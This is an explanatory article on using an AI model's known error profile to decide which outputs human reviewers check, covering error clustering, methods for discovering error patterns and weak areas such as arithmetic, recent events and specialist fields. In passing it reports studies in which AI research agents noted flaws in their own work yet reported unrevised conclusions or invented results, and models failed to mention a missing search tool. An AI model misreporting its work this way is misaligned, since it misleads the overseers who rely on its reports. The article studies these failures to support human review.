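# Using a model's known error profile to decide what humans should check

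## What is an error profile, and why use one to decide what to check?

An error profile is a record of the kinds of tasks or statements that a particular AI model gets wrong more often than usual. For a large language model (a program that writes text in reply to a request), the record might list long multiplications, events of the past few months and details of customs law. Reviewers seldom have time to check everything a model produces. They could use a profile to focus on the output most likely to contain errors and leave most of the rest unchecked.

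Suppose a company is thinking of selling home batteries and has a model write a report on the market. The report contains 200 statements that a reader could check. Some are calculations, such as growth rates and regional totals. Others are recent figures, such as last quarter's sales, or specialist claims about battery chemistry or import rules. The rest are general description. The reviewer knows business but no chemistry, and has an hour before the report goes to the board. At three minutes a check, the reviewer can check only 20 of the 200 statements.

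The case is invented, but the situation is common. Lockey and Gillespie (2025), in *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*, note that Deloitte Australia apologised for an A$440,000 government report with multiple AI-generated errors. Their own global research found that 66% of employees who use AI at work had relied on its output without evaluating it. Reviewers can also miss errors. Hom (2026), in *AI Output*, discusses accounting firms that published data an AI had made up. In some cases, the AI had cited nonexistent sources and the human reviewers had not noticed.

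### The basic terms

The checking budget is the reviewer's hour, or the 20 checks that fit into it. A slice is a group of outputs that share a describable feature, such as "sums with more than five digits" or "sales figures from the last three months". The reviewer has to be able to see the feature before knowing whether the output is right. "Statements the model made up" is useless as a slice because a reviewer can't tell which statements those are before checking them.

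An error profile names one or more slices. Errors inside them are in-profile errors, and all others are out-of-profile errors. A slice on which the model often fails will still contain plenty of correct answers, a point that Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, stress in their own definitions. They measure a slice in two ways:

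- error share = wrong outputs in the slice ÷ all the model's wrong outputs
- error ratio = wrong outputs in the slice ÷ right outputs in the slice

(Their word for the error share is "coverage", which has another meaning in related research.) Error share and error ratio each make up for a weakness in the other. A slice as broad as "complex problem solving" may contain most of a model's errors, and so have a high error share, but also contain so many correct answers that a warning about it is useless. A very narrow slice can have a very high error ratio but account for almost none of the errors.

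Say that the battery report has ten wrong statements and that the profile names a single slice, recent figures:

| | Statements | Wrong | Error share | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent figures | 30 | 6 | 60% | 0.25 |
| Everything else | 170 | 4 | 40% | 0.02 |
| Whole report | 200 | 10 | 100% | 0.05 |

Of 20 statements a reviewer picks at random, one will be wrong on average, compared with four if the reviewer picks all 20 from the recent figures.

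A reviewer can check a wrong statement and still not notice that it is wrong. The detection rate is the fraction of wrong items that a reviewer recognises as wrong when checking them. At a detection rate of 75%, the reviewer with the profile catches three errors on average and the one without it catches fewer than one. Even with the profile, seven errors still reach the board. The reviewer checked one of them and missed the error, two are among the ten recent figures the reviewer did not get to within the hour, and four are outside the profile, so nobody checked them.

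In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) distinguish overreliance, which is accepting a model's output when it is wrong, from underreliance, which is failing to accept it when it is correct. An error profile could lead to either. The reviewer might accept the 170 statements that the profile does not mention without checking them, or delete correct figures among the 24 recent ones.

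### How a profile differs from an accuracy figure and a confidence score

The battery report is 95% accurate. That figure helps in deciding whether to use the model at all and in estimating that about ten statements need correcting, but it doesn't help in finding them. Another model with the same accuracy may need a different review. If its ten errors were spread evenly across the kinds of statement in the report, choosing 20 statements to check by kind would, on average, find no more errors than choosing them at random.

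A confidence score is a number that estimates how likely one output is to be right. Unlike a profile, it can distinguish between two statements of the same kind. Judged by the profile alone, all 30 recent figures are equally suspect, although 24 of them are fine. But a profile exists before the report does, so a manager who knows that a model is weak on import rules can book a customs lawyer in advance, or tell the model to leave import rules out. A profile also describes a class of outputs in ordinary language, so anyone with a set of test questions can find out whether it is true. A reviewer can use both, and experiments are needed to find out which is the better guide.

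### Why checking is costly

An error profile is useful because checking a model's output takes effort. Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech who studies how people work with automated decision aids, describes this effort in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), which first appeared in The Conversation and was republished by the Kansas Press Association in November. She uses the term "verification burden" for the time and mental energy people spend finding out whether a model's output is accurate and fit for its purpose. She argues that this burden is the effort of trying to regain authority over work that one has partly handed to a machine while staying responsible for the result. The engineer David Woods described the same problem in 1985, long before language models.

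Part of the burden of checking is mental. People generally know when they have finished making something, but checking has no obvious stopping point. The checker does not know whether there is an error, where it might be or what form it might take. Feigh compares the model to a fast, polished intern whose good and bad work sound equally confident, which leaves the checker few clues about where to look harder. She also cites findings from psychology that people remember what they produced themselves far better than what they only read, and that they tend to believe text that reads easily. Much of that research predates AI-written text, so applying it to report-checking is an inference, though a natural one.

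Checking also takes time, and finding an error means correcting it and checking again. The work is discouraging because an hour of it may show only that nothing was wrong. Feigh notes that people may gradually become less vigilant when a system is usually right.

The total burden of checking is less clear. Feigh cites a 2025 trial in which experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI than without it. That figure reflects the tools available at the time. The developers also believed they had been faster, and this finding may prove more durable, because people who misjudge how long checking takes will also plan badly for it. Feigh says that such studies do not establish a universal verification "tax". Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, makes a stronger claim about lawyers. The paper argues that because lawyers must be honest with courts, every gain in speed from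 AI brings a matching duty to check the output by hand, so the net value is often negligible. This argument is strongest where every statement must be checked, whatever its kind. An error profile is most useful where some errors are tolerable and the aim is to catch as many as possible in the time available.

*Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-made course materials, divides a closely related problem, which it calls the judgement burden, into two parts. These are how much the quality of the output varies, which determines how much checking people need to do, and who is responsible for that checking. The study calls the burden regressive because the students who know least have the most trouble telling good material from bad. A reviewer checking claims from outside her own field will probably have similar trouble.

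Producing more output makes the shortage worse. MIT's Sloan School of Management describes companies whose AI tools write thousands of lines of code in minutes, more than any one person can realistically audit, and notes that the code often ships anyway. Tate and Yang (2026), in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, warn that expert reviewers then resign, and that junior colleagues who trust the output more approve it faster. They want organisations to design and budget for human review, since a nominal human in the loop is not enough. But even a generous budget won't cover everything, so someone has to choose what to leave unchecked.

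A profile relieves only some of this burden. It narrows down where an error might be and often what form it might take, such as an out-of-date figure or a slip in a long sum. Each check still takes three minutes, and the reviewer still needs enough knowledge to judge the answer and the motivation to do it.

### Three conditions

Using an error profile to decide what to check makes sense only if three things are true. The model's errors have to cluster in places that people can describe. Reviewers have to use that knowledge well. And errors elsewhere have to be rare, or someone has to watch for them in another way.

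An error profile requires errors that cluster, because without clusters there is nothing to put in it. Researchers look for clusters by sorting the test questions that a model got wrong, either by existing labels such as school subject or with software that groups similar questions. If the errors are scattered over many small types, Stringham and colleagues point out, the types will be too numerous to remember and too specific to apply widely. How much clustering is enough depends on the stakes. A hospital may want to warn its doctors about an error ratio of 0.33, or one wrong answer in four, even if that might otherwise seem too low to bother users with. The profile also has to be based on the model in use, since two models can fail on different parts of the same test.

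Even an accurate profile is useful only if reviewers can act on it. They have to recognise that a statement belongs to the slice, check it, see the error and correct it, and they can fail at any of these steps. Feigh reports that people tend to class an AI agent as either capable or incapable, whereas using a profile requires them to trust some parts of a report and doubt others. Reviewers may also lack the necessary expertise. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), which proposes rules for research done jointly by people and AI, observes that a senior researcher may easily assess a familiar method but lack the knowledge to evaluate a claim from another field. If the profile for the battery report also named chemistry, it would direct this reviewer to claims on which her detection rate may be close to zero. The paper proposes passing such claims to a reviewer from the right field and holding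 up the work that depends on them until that person has finished.

Vasconcelos and colleagues treat overreliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. In their experiments, 731 people solved mazes with the help of a simulated AI, and overreliance fell when the AI's explanations were easier to follow and when a correct answer paid more. By that logic, an error profile should help, because it makes each check more likely to find an error. However, a maze is far easier to check than a claim about import duties, and extra work can also put people off. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment with 2,784 participants who reviewed AI suggestions, found that people who had to correct the errors they flagged engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions.

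The condition about errors elsewhere is the easiest to forget, since a reviewer who follows the profile faithfully never sees them. The battery report has four such errors in 170 statements, about one in 42. Psychologists who study visual search, the task of spotting a target among other things, have found that people miss a much larger fraction of targets when targets are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners are prone to this too, and that the effect has been hard to eliminate. Targets turn up in well under 1% of cases in cancer screening and baggage checks, according to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. Reading a report is different from scanning an X-ray, but Feigh does draw the comparison with airport security. If the comparison holds, then the more of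 a model's errors a profile covers, the lower the detection rate may be on the few it leaves out.

The obvious safeguard is a random audit, which checks items picked by chance, regardless of the profile. It is a weak way to catch errors in any one report. If the reviewer used five of her 20 checks on the 170 statements outside the profile, she would come across an out-of-profile error in roughly one report out of eight. But over a hundred such reports, those checks would turn up about a dozen wrong statements if she recognised every one, enough to estimate roughly how often the model makes errors outside the profile.

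## Do a model's errors form patterns, and how are the patterns found?

Not everyone agrees that language models' errors cluster enough to form a profile. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) write that AI errors come "without any clustering around particular topics". A model might be as likely to get calculus wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats, and it would sound just as confident. They contrast this with human mistakes, which cluster at the edges of what a person knows. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, and may well admit to not knowing calculus.

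Taken literally, this would make error profiles pointless. But in the next sentence Schneier and Sanders say only that model mistakes tend to be "more evenly distributed" than people's, so they could still cluster a good deal. They give examples but no counts, and some of their other examples are patterns. Models remember the beginning and end of a long document better than the middle, and they tend to guess familiar place names when the right answer is an exotic one. Neither pattern is defined by topic, but a reviewer can see which statements in a summary come from the middle of a long document.

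### How strongly do errors cluster?

Error share (the fraction of all the model's errors that fall inside a slice) and error ratio (wrong outputs divided by right ones within the slice) make the dispute measurable. An error ratio of r equals an error rate of r ÷ (1 + r). Stringham and colleagues set their threshold at a ratio of 0.5, which means the model is wrong at least a third of the time. They then searched two sets of already labeled test questions for labels that met the threshold.

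One set was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Every mathematics subject passed the threshold for GPT-3.5-turbo, so the slices contained 100% of the model's mathematical errors. This profile wouldn't help a reviewer choose which mathematical answers to check, because all of them fall in the slices. In health, two subjects passed and contained 36.7% of the errors.

The other set, MathCAMPS, has 4,900 school maths problems sorted under 49 curriculum standards, such as solving a particular type of equation. Five standards passed for GPT-3.5-turbo and accounted for 37.6% of its errors. Only one passed for GPT-4o, and it accounted for 11.2% of that model's errors.

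If the five standards with 37.6% of GPT-3.5-turbo's errors are of average size, at 100 problems each, they make up about a tenth of the test, and checks inside them would find nearly four times as many errors as the same number of random checks. GPT-4o's one standard, if also average, would be about 2% of the test, and checks there would find more than five times as many. Stringham and colleagues left out a standard with 0% accuracy to avoid skewing the analysis, so the real clustering may have been stronger. Schneier and Sanders are therefore wrong that errors don't cluster at all. But 62.4% of GPT-3.5-turbo's errors and 88.8% of GPT-4o's lay outside these standards, so a reviewer who checked only those standards would have missed most of the errors.

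These models are now several generations old. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 current models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 short tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. Each model tried each task six times. About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, most often misjudging a position or direction, or miscounting objects.

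This clustering is real but mild, because 58% of the tasks came with a picture. If all the perception errors fell on those tasks, the models got roughly 12% of them wrong and 6% of the rest. The error ratio for picture tasks is then about 0.14, far below the threshold of 0.5. A threshold that suited GPT-3.5-turbo would leave many current models with an empty profile. Stringham and colleagues note that finding the rare failures of a very accurate model may take a lower threshold.

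The tasks came in groups of four near-copies, with names, details or layout changed. The results within these groups favour Schneier and Sanders. A model that failed a task because it lacked the skill should usually fail the near-copies too, but the models mostly didn't. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the groups with any failure had just one failing task, and the model solved the other three on all six attempts. The correlation between failures within a group was only 0.09 to 0.20, where 1 would mean that the four tasks always pass or fail together.

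Yet the failures weren't random either, because different models often failed the same task. In one group of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, with 78 failures in 108 attempts, while the other three versions had only 11 failures combined. But reviewers can't use this pattern until someone can describe what makes that version hard. Models are also often inconsistent on the same task. Kelly and colleagues attribute roughly half of the shortfall on their strictest measure to tasks that a model got right on some attempts and wrong on others. For these tasks, a reviewer can't tell from a description of the task whether the attempt she is checking is right.

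Errors cluster even in medical genetics, a text-only field where current models are nearly perfect. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found that the remaining errors were concentrated in questions that required Bayesian reasoning (revising a probability in light of new evidence) and questions about areas where the science is still changing. On the hardest questions, the models chose the same wrong answers. It seems fair to expect errors to cluster by broad type of reasoning or subject, but not to expect one error to predict the next.

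### How do researchers find the patterns?

The oldest way to find patterns in a model's errors is to read the failures and sort them by hand. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, which studies AI agents that carry out whole research projects. Experts read complete runs, including the code, logs, data and final report, and noted every failure. They grouped and regrouped the notes until further reading turned up nothing new. Over five rounds, three experts then independently labelled the same 50 runs and revised the categories to settle their disagreements. They ended with 45 patterns and an agreement score of 0.85, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The full set of 800 runs was too large to read this way, so an AI judge labelled it. The judge's agreement with the experts was 0.75.

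Sorting errors by hand can reveal patterns that no ready-made label describes. Fei and colleagues found that the most common one, in 82.5% of runs, was that the agent identified a serious flaw in its own work, wrote it down and then reported the unrevised conclusion anyway. This suggests reading the agent's notes on its own work before its conclusions. The most frequent patterns were much the same across all eight systems, but the rate of fabrication varied widely, with invented results in 3 of 100 runs with Claude Opus 4.8 and 36 of 100 with Qwen3.7-max. An error profile borrowed from another model might therefore be accurate about overclaiming but far off on how often the model invents results.

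Grouping errors by existing labels takes much less work, requires no reading, and leaves no doubt about which questions belong to a slice. Stringham and colleagues used this method to get the figures above. But it can only find patterns that the people who wrote the labels had in mind, so the errors may still cluster in some other way even if no label passes the threshold.

Clustering software tries to do without labels. It first converts each question into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that questions with similar meanings get similar lists. One can treat the lists as points in space and look for places where errors lie close together. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, built an algorithm of this kind for teaching people when to rely on a model. It works as follows:

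1. For each question, record the correct answer, the model's answer, what people answered alone and whether they relied on the model when they had it. This shows whether relying on the model or ignoring it would have been better.
2. Search for a region of the space in which one of those two choices would improve most on what people actually did. A region has a centre c, a radius γ and a set of weights w that stretch some dimensions and shrink others. A question with embedding e and model answer a belongs to the region if ‖w ∘ ((e, a) − c)‖ < γ, or in words, if its weighted distance from the centre is less than the radius.
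3. Favour regions of a reasonable size (in one test, between 1% and 20% of the data) in which most questions call for the same choice, and keep a region only if the improvement is large enough. Then search for the next one.
4. Show a language model 15 examples from inside the region and five from outside, and ask for a description that separates them.
5. Find the outside example that best fits the description and the inside example that fits it worst. Add both to the examples and ask for a new description. Repeat this a few times.

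The last step matters because the first description of a region often leaves out what is special about it. One region, for example, contained pictures of empty highways at night. The first description covered the highway, the night and the weather but not the lack of cars, because captions seldom describe what is absent. After the algorithm found a picture of a busy city street at night as a counterexample, the description changed to clear, uncongested highways.

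Mozannar and colleagues tested the search by simulating people and models with known strong and weak areas and comparing the regions it found with the true ones. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is about what chance would give, the algorithm scored 0.17 on MMLU questions, 0.07 on everyday photographs and 0.02 on road scenes. These scores are low, although the algorithm beat the rival methods on the first two. Regions can improve decisions on average without matching the real boundaries of a weakness, but a reviewer needs a close match.

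The remaining and simplest approach is to give a language model all the questions that another model got wrong and ask what they have in common. Stringham and colleagues call this direct prompting and compare it with three other methods. The first also shows the language model the correctly answered questions, for contrast. The second is the algorithm of Mozannar and colleagues, adapted to look only for the model's failures. The third, called mapper graphs, links overlapping clusters and merges neighbours as long as the product of error ratio and error share keeps rising.

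### How well do these methods recover known patterns?

Stringham and colleagues tested the four methods against the labels that had passed the 0.5 threshold. For each known pattern, they took the closest description a method had produced, and a language model rated the match from 1 (none) to 5 (perfect). Its ratings of the direct-prompting results differed from a human judge's by only 0.05 points on average. When the researchers read the descriptions themselves, they found that descriptions rated 4 generally gave enough detail to teach from, those rated 3 often left out something essential, and those rated 2 were too far off to be useful.

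The scores below come from seven combinations of a model and a set of questions (six for mapper graphs).

| Method | Lowest score | Highest score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 2.86 | 4.47 | 3.6 |
| Prompting with right and wrong answers | 2.40 | 3.43 | 3.0 |
| Clustering (Mozannar and colleagues) | 2.40 | 3.13 | 2.9 |
| Mapper graphs | 1.67 | 4.53 | 3.2 |

Direct prompting scored close to 4 on several combinations. The clustering algorithm never scored above 3.25, even when it was also given the failing model's written reasoning. Stringham and colleagues conclude that poor descriptions may explain why teaching people these patterns showed no benefit in the earlier work. It is less clear that clustering itself is at fault, since mapper graphs also rely on embeddings and produced both the best and worst scores.

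The test's designers acknowledge a more serious limitation. The test measures only whether a method finds the known patterns, and there is not yet an automatic way to judge the method's other results. A method that produced a hundred descriptions, ninety of them false, could still score well. For a reviewer with only 20 checks, every false pattern uses up some of them. Also, GPT-4o wrote the descriptions for the two prompting methods, and a current model might well do better.

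All of these methods can find weaknesses only in areas that the test questions cover. If a test contains nothing about import rules, clustering the errors will not reveal a weakness there. *ProbeLLM* (2026) describes a partial remedy, a program that searches for new questions that a model gets wrong and groups the failures as it goes. The program found a substantially broader range of failures than fixed tests did.

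Another recent method uses the wrong answers as well as the questions. A model can fail a question about differential equations because it slipped in arithmetic or because it misread the question, and the topic label doesn't show which. Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, had a language model read about 7,000 wrong answers from 83 models and give the first major error in each a short label. It then merged the labels into 17 categories, which covered about 95% of the errors. In three tests known for requiring hard reasoning, roughly 44% of the errors had little to do with reasoning, such as miscalculations, miscounts and missing parts of the answer.

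Causes are harder to use than topics for choosing what to check. A reviewer can at least look for a "computation error" in the sums, but she can't pick out the statements with a "logical reasoning error" before reading them closely. Answers that leave out something the user asked for are the second most common of the 17 categories, and the one Ashury-Tahan and colleagues consider most neglected. To find such an omission in the battery report, a reviewer would have to compare the report with the original request, because checking its statements one at a time, in any order, will never turn up a missing one.

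### When is a slice too broad or too narrow?

Suppose that 120 of the 200 statements in the battery report contain a number, and that eight of the ten errors are among them. The slice "statements with numbers" then has an error share of 80%, higher than the 60% for recent figures, because it contains most of the report. But its error ratio is only 0.07, so 20 checks inside it would find 1.3 wrong statements on average, barely more than the one that random checking finds.

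Descriptions written by language models easily become this broad. When Stringham and colleagues supplied the failing model's reasoning along with its wrong answers, the descriptions sometimes got worse, shifting towards remarks about how complex a problem was or how many steps it took. Similarly, Mozannar and colleagues' algorithm described a set of apple pictures as "fruit" when it had no examples from outside the set for contrast.

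A slice such as "import duties on battery cells from one country" has the opposite fault. The report might contain only two such statements, one of them wrong. The error ratio is high, at 1.0, and checking both statements is well worth the six minutes, but nine errors remain.

Error rates are also hard to measure on narrow slices. If a model gets three out of six test questions wrong, its true error rate on that kind of question could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 88%. With 30 wrong out of 60, the range shrinks to between 37% and 63%. Anyone who examines enough small slices will also find some that look bad by chance. Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of questions of every kind, so it has no particular weaknesses. If 1,200 of its answers are sorted into 200 slices of six, about six or seven slices will contain at least two errors, enough to reach the 0.5 threshold. Reviewers using a profile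 built from those slices would be checking places where errors are no more common than anywhere else.

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for choosing how broad each weakness in the profile should be. A language model first describes the skill that each test question requires. Software then groups questions that require similar skills and splits each group into smaller ones, forming a tree that runs from the full test down to single questions. Starting at the top, the program tests whether accuracy in each group is significantly below a chosen level. It adds a group to the profile only if all of its reasonably large subgroups are below that level too. If a model is poor at algebra overall but good at the four basic operations, "algebra" is too broad, and the program searches narrower groups, perhaps "abstract algebra".

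Finer divisions can matter a good deal. On one set of competition maths problems, GPT-4o mini scored 75.1% on counting combinations and arrangements but 49.1% on geometry that involves trigonometry. To check the method, Zeng and colleagues simulated test results for a model with ten known weaknesses, and their tree generally recovered these better than two earlier methods did. They also tried the profiles on questions not used to build them, including questions from a different maths test, and accuracy in the weak areas was generally low there too. This second result matters more to reviewers than the comparison with earlier methods, because their own material will never be identical to the test. But the method doesn't correct for the number of groups it tests, so some of the weaknesses it finds could be due to chance. Users have to allow for that by setting a stricter significance level.

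### Do models fail on what people find difficult?

If models mostly failed on the items people find hard, reviewers could check whatever looks hard without needing an error profile. In 2024 there was good evidence that this would partly work. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models, up to and including GPT-4, on sums, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical tasks such as reformatting text. It rated each item's difficulty by the percentage of people expected to fail it, which depended largely on visible features such as the number of letters in an anagram or how little known a city is. Almost every model was less accurate on more difficult items.

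But the models also made many errors on easy items. No model in the LLaMA family reached 60% accuracy even at the lowest level of difficulty, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard items. Newer models also declined fewer questions and gave plausible wrong answers instead. Easy additions and many of the anagrams, which are simple to check, were the only tasks where people judging the answers seldom accepted a wrong one. A reviewer guided by difficulty alone would have found more errors than one who checked at random, but would have trusted many wrong answers to easy items.

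Results since then are mixed. In *Humanity's First Exam*, models tended to do worse on the kinds of task that people did better on (a correlation of −0.64 across 19 kinds). People were least accurate on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while counting objects was among the easiest tasks for people and the hardest for models. Kelly and colleagues had deliberately collected tasks that seem simple to people but are hard for models, so this pattern may be much weaker in ordinary work. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on the puzzles that more people had solved, though GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles on which all three human judgments had failed. In *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), which looked at models that grade children's short written answers, agreement among human graders on a question did not predict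 how well the models would grade it. The models had trouble with things that hardly bother a human grader, such as children's spelling.

Several of the researchers behind the 2024 study have since replaced its single scale of human difficulty with 18 scales. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) rates the demands of each question on these scales, which include logical reasoning, several fields of knowledge and how unusual the question is. A model's results on about 16,000 rated questions give it a level of ability on each scale. If a question demands level 4 on a scale where the model has reached only level 2, the model will probably fail, and the gap explains why. Predictions from these ratings were more accurate than those of programs trained directly on the text of the questions,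 especially for new kinds of task. The approach estimates the chance of error for a single question, as a confidence score does, but it uses properties that a person can read and dispute, as a profile does.

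## Are arithmetic, recent events and specialist fields still where models fail?

Models have trouble with long sums, recent events and specialist details for known reasons, which still apply to newer models. Many people would list all three in an error profile without running any tests. But many models can now use a calculator and a search engine, and when they do, different errors reach the reader.

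### Arithmetic

A language model reads and writes text in short chunks called tokens, so it doesn't read a number digit by digit as a person would. Software splits the text into tokens first, and the splitting differs between models. GPT-5's software cuts a long number into groups of three digits from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. The value that "123" represents therefore depends on how many digits follow it.

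*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a likely reason why models misalign numbers when adding them, as if one number were written a few columns too far to the side. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o most often misaligned the numbers by three digits, and GPT-5 was more accurate when the numbers' length in digits was a multiple of three.

The other common error is in carrying. A model writes its answer from the left, so it has to anticipate carries from columns it hasn't reached, whereas people add from the right and already know each carry. The model tends to go wrong where a column adds up to 9 or 10, by carrying when it shouldn't or failing to carry when it should. If it errs on each such column with probability p, a sum with n of them is right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 1%, ten such columns reduce accuracy to about 90%. Bie and colleagues found that the carrying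 errors largely fitted this formula. Misalignment and carrying together accounted for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's.

Their test used numbers of up to 100 digits, and few business reports contain even a 20-digit number. Multiplication becomes difficult with far fewer digits. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications without writing out any steps, but even frontier models can't solve five-digit ones this way.

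Running code removes nearly all of these errors. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run short programs, its accuracy stayed close to 100% at every length, and the remaining errors came from not running code or from miscopying the result. "Long sums" is therefore an outdated entry in the error profile of a frontier model that runs code. A better entry is "sums for which the model ran no code", provided the reviewer can see whether it ran any.

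Models may still be weak at arithmetic when they work without tools. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, notes that reliance on tools increasingly overshadows research on models' own arithmetic. Skill at advanced mathematics doesn't rule out arithmetic errors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, but that benchmark doesn't measure long addition without tools.

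Small models still often get arithmetic wrong when they have no calculator. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, tested five of them on 16,991 multiplications of up to three digits by four digits, and accuracy ranged from 25% to 61%. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average, so a reviewer who asks whether a figure looks plausible will miss most of them.

A calculator also doesn't catch wrong inputs. If the growth rate in the battery report is calculated from an outdated sales figure, it can be wrong even when the arithmetic is correct.

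### Recent events

Developers collect a model's training text up to a certain date, the training cutoff. GPT-5's reported cutoff is September 2024, according to *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026). When OpenAI released the model in August 2025, its training text was almost a year out of date.

We can't tell exactly which events a model knows about from its training cutoff alone. *FutureBench* (2026), a set of 3,629 questions about events before and after several models' cutoffs, therefore first tests what each model can answer unaided. Reviewers should also treat a model's claims about the last months before its cutoff as doubtful.

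When asked about events after its training cutoff, a model may give an answer that used to be true or make one up. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) counted both errors in six small open models, and Llama 2, which had the earliest cutoff, made the most of each. The outdated answer is probably harder to catch, since a reviewer who looks it up may find an old page that confirms it.

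Search can make models much more accurate on factual questions. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 got 30.6% of questions right from memory and 73.2% in the part of the test that allowed search. Gemini 3 Pro got 76.4% and 83.8%. The two parts test different things, so the gaps are only a rough measure of what search adds. Still, the figures suggest that a reviewer should worry much more about a memory-only answer from Claude Opus 4.5 than about one from Gemini 3 Pro.

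A model can fail to use search even when it is available. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) was designed to study this with 400 questions, half of which depend on facts from news articles published in November 2025. A model may also fail to mention that it couldn't search. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that removes the search tool from a task that would normally need it. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the missing tool in its final message ten times as often as its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

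If the model had search, "recent figures" is therefore too broad a category to check in the battery report. A sales figure that links to last quarter's accounts is much less suspect than one with no source, and the reviewer can see at a glance whether a figure has a source.

### Specialist fields

Models tend to be less reliable on facts that appear rarely in their training text. Specialist fields have many such facts, and models have the same problem in languages with little text online. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models short questions about artworks and research papers that were either real but obscure or invented. The models declined to answer more often about the invented ones and had more trouble with the real ones. Fan and colleagues suspect that a few traces in the training text are enough to encourage a guess, because the guess will sometimes be right.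 The field seemed to make little difference, so "little-known court cases" may be a better entry in an error profile than "law".

Recall without search has improved quickly. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and engineering, on which the best model's accuracy was 39%. On the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 79%, even though this version leaves out questions that had become too easy. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 67, so it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and declined or only partly answered the other 9%. When it didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time.

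Gemini 4 Carbon did so only 4% of the time. Reviewers should worry more about confident answers on obscure points when working with Fable 5.2, and more about gaps when working with Gemini 4 Carbon.

In law, a model can score well on average and still get something wrong in most tasks. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* page ranks that model first of 151 on LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, with 88.56%. On longer legal tasks, Mythos 5 met 92.0% of the requirements on average but met all of them in only 16.91% of tasks, according to figures that a Hacker News user copied from Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. If an error profile only names law, the reviewer would have to check the whole document.

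The same copied figures include scores of 90.5% to 93.2% on three multilingual tests, so the entry "Anything not in English" is probably obsolete. But an average over many languages can hide a weak score in one of them, so someone who works in a small language should test the model in that language separately.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 64.7 out of 100 on HealthBench Professional, a test of how well models serve clinicians, up from 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The score measures the quality of answers, so 64.7 doesn't mean that a third of the advice was wrong.

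### What search leaves behind

The main test in *HalluHard* is closer to the reviewer's situation. Fan and colleagues asked models for detailed, sourced answers to hard questions, with two follow-up questions each. Another model then opened the cited sources and checked whether each claim had a real source that supported it. The table gives the percentage of claims that failed. For coding, it gives the percentage of answers that contained a nonexistent package or function, so the coding row can't be compared with the others.

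| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research questions | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Coding | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |

Without search, a profile of Claude Opus 4.5 should clearly have ranked research and medicine ahead of law for human checking. With search, its error rates in the three fields were almost equal, so naming any of them would hardly have helped. GPT-5.2, run in its "thinking" mode, still had much higher error rates in research and medicine than in law when it used search. These models are about a year old and the questions were deliberately hard, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary work in late 2026. The checking model also disagreed with human checkers on about one claim in eight when judging whether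 a source supported it.

Search mainly changed the kind of error. On research questions, it cut the share of Claude Opus 4.5's claims with a wrong or missing reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, but in 29.5% of claims the source still didn't support what the model had written. For GPT-5.2 with search, the figures were 6.4% and 51.6%. A reviewer who only checked that each source existed would have missed most of these errors. Fan and colleagues think titles are easier for models because they appear all over the web, while the details are often only in the full text, which may be a PDF the model can't open.

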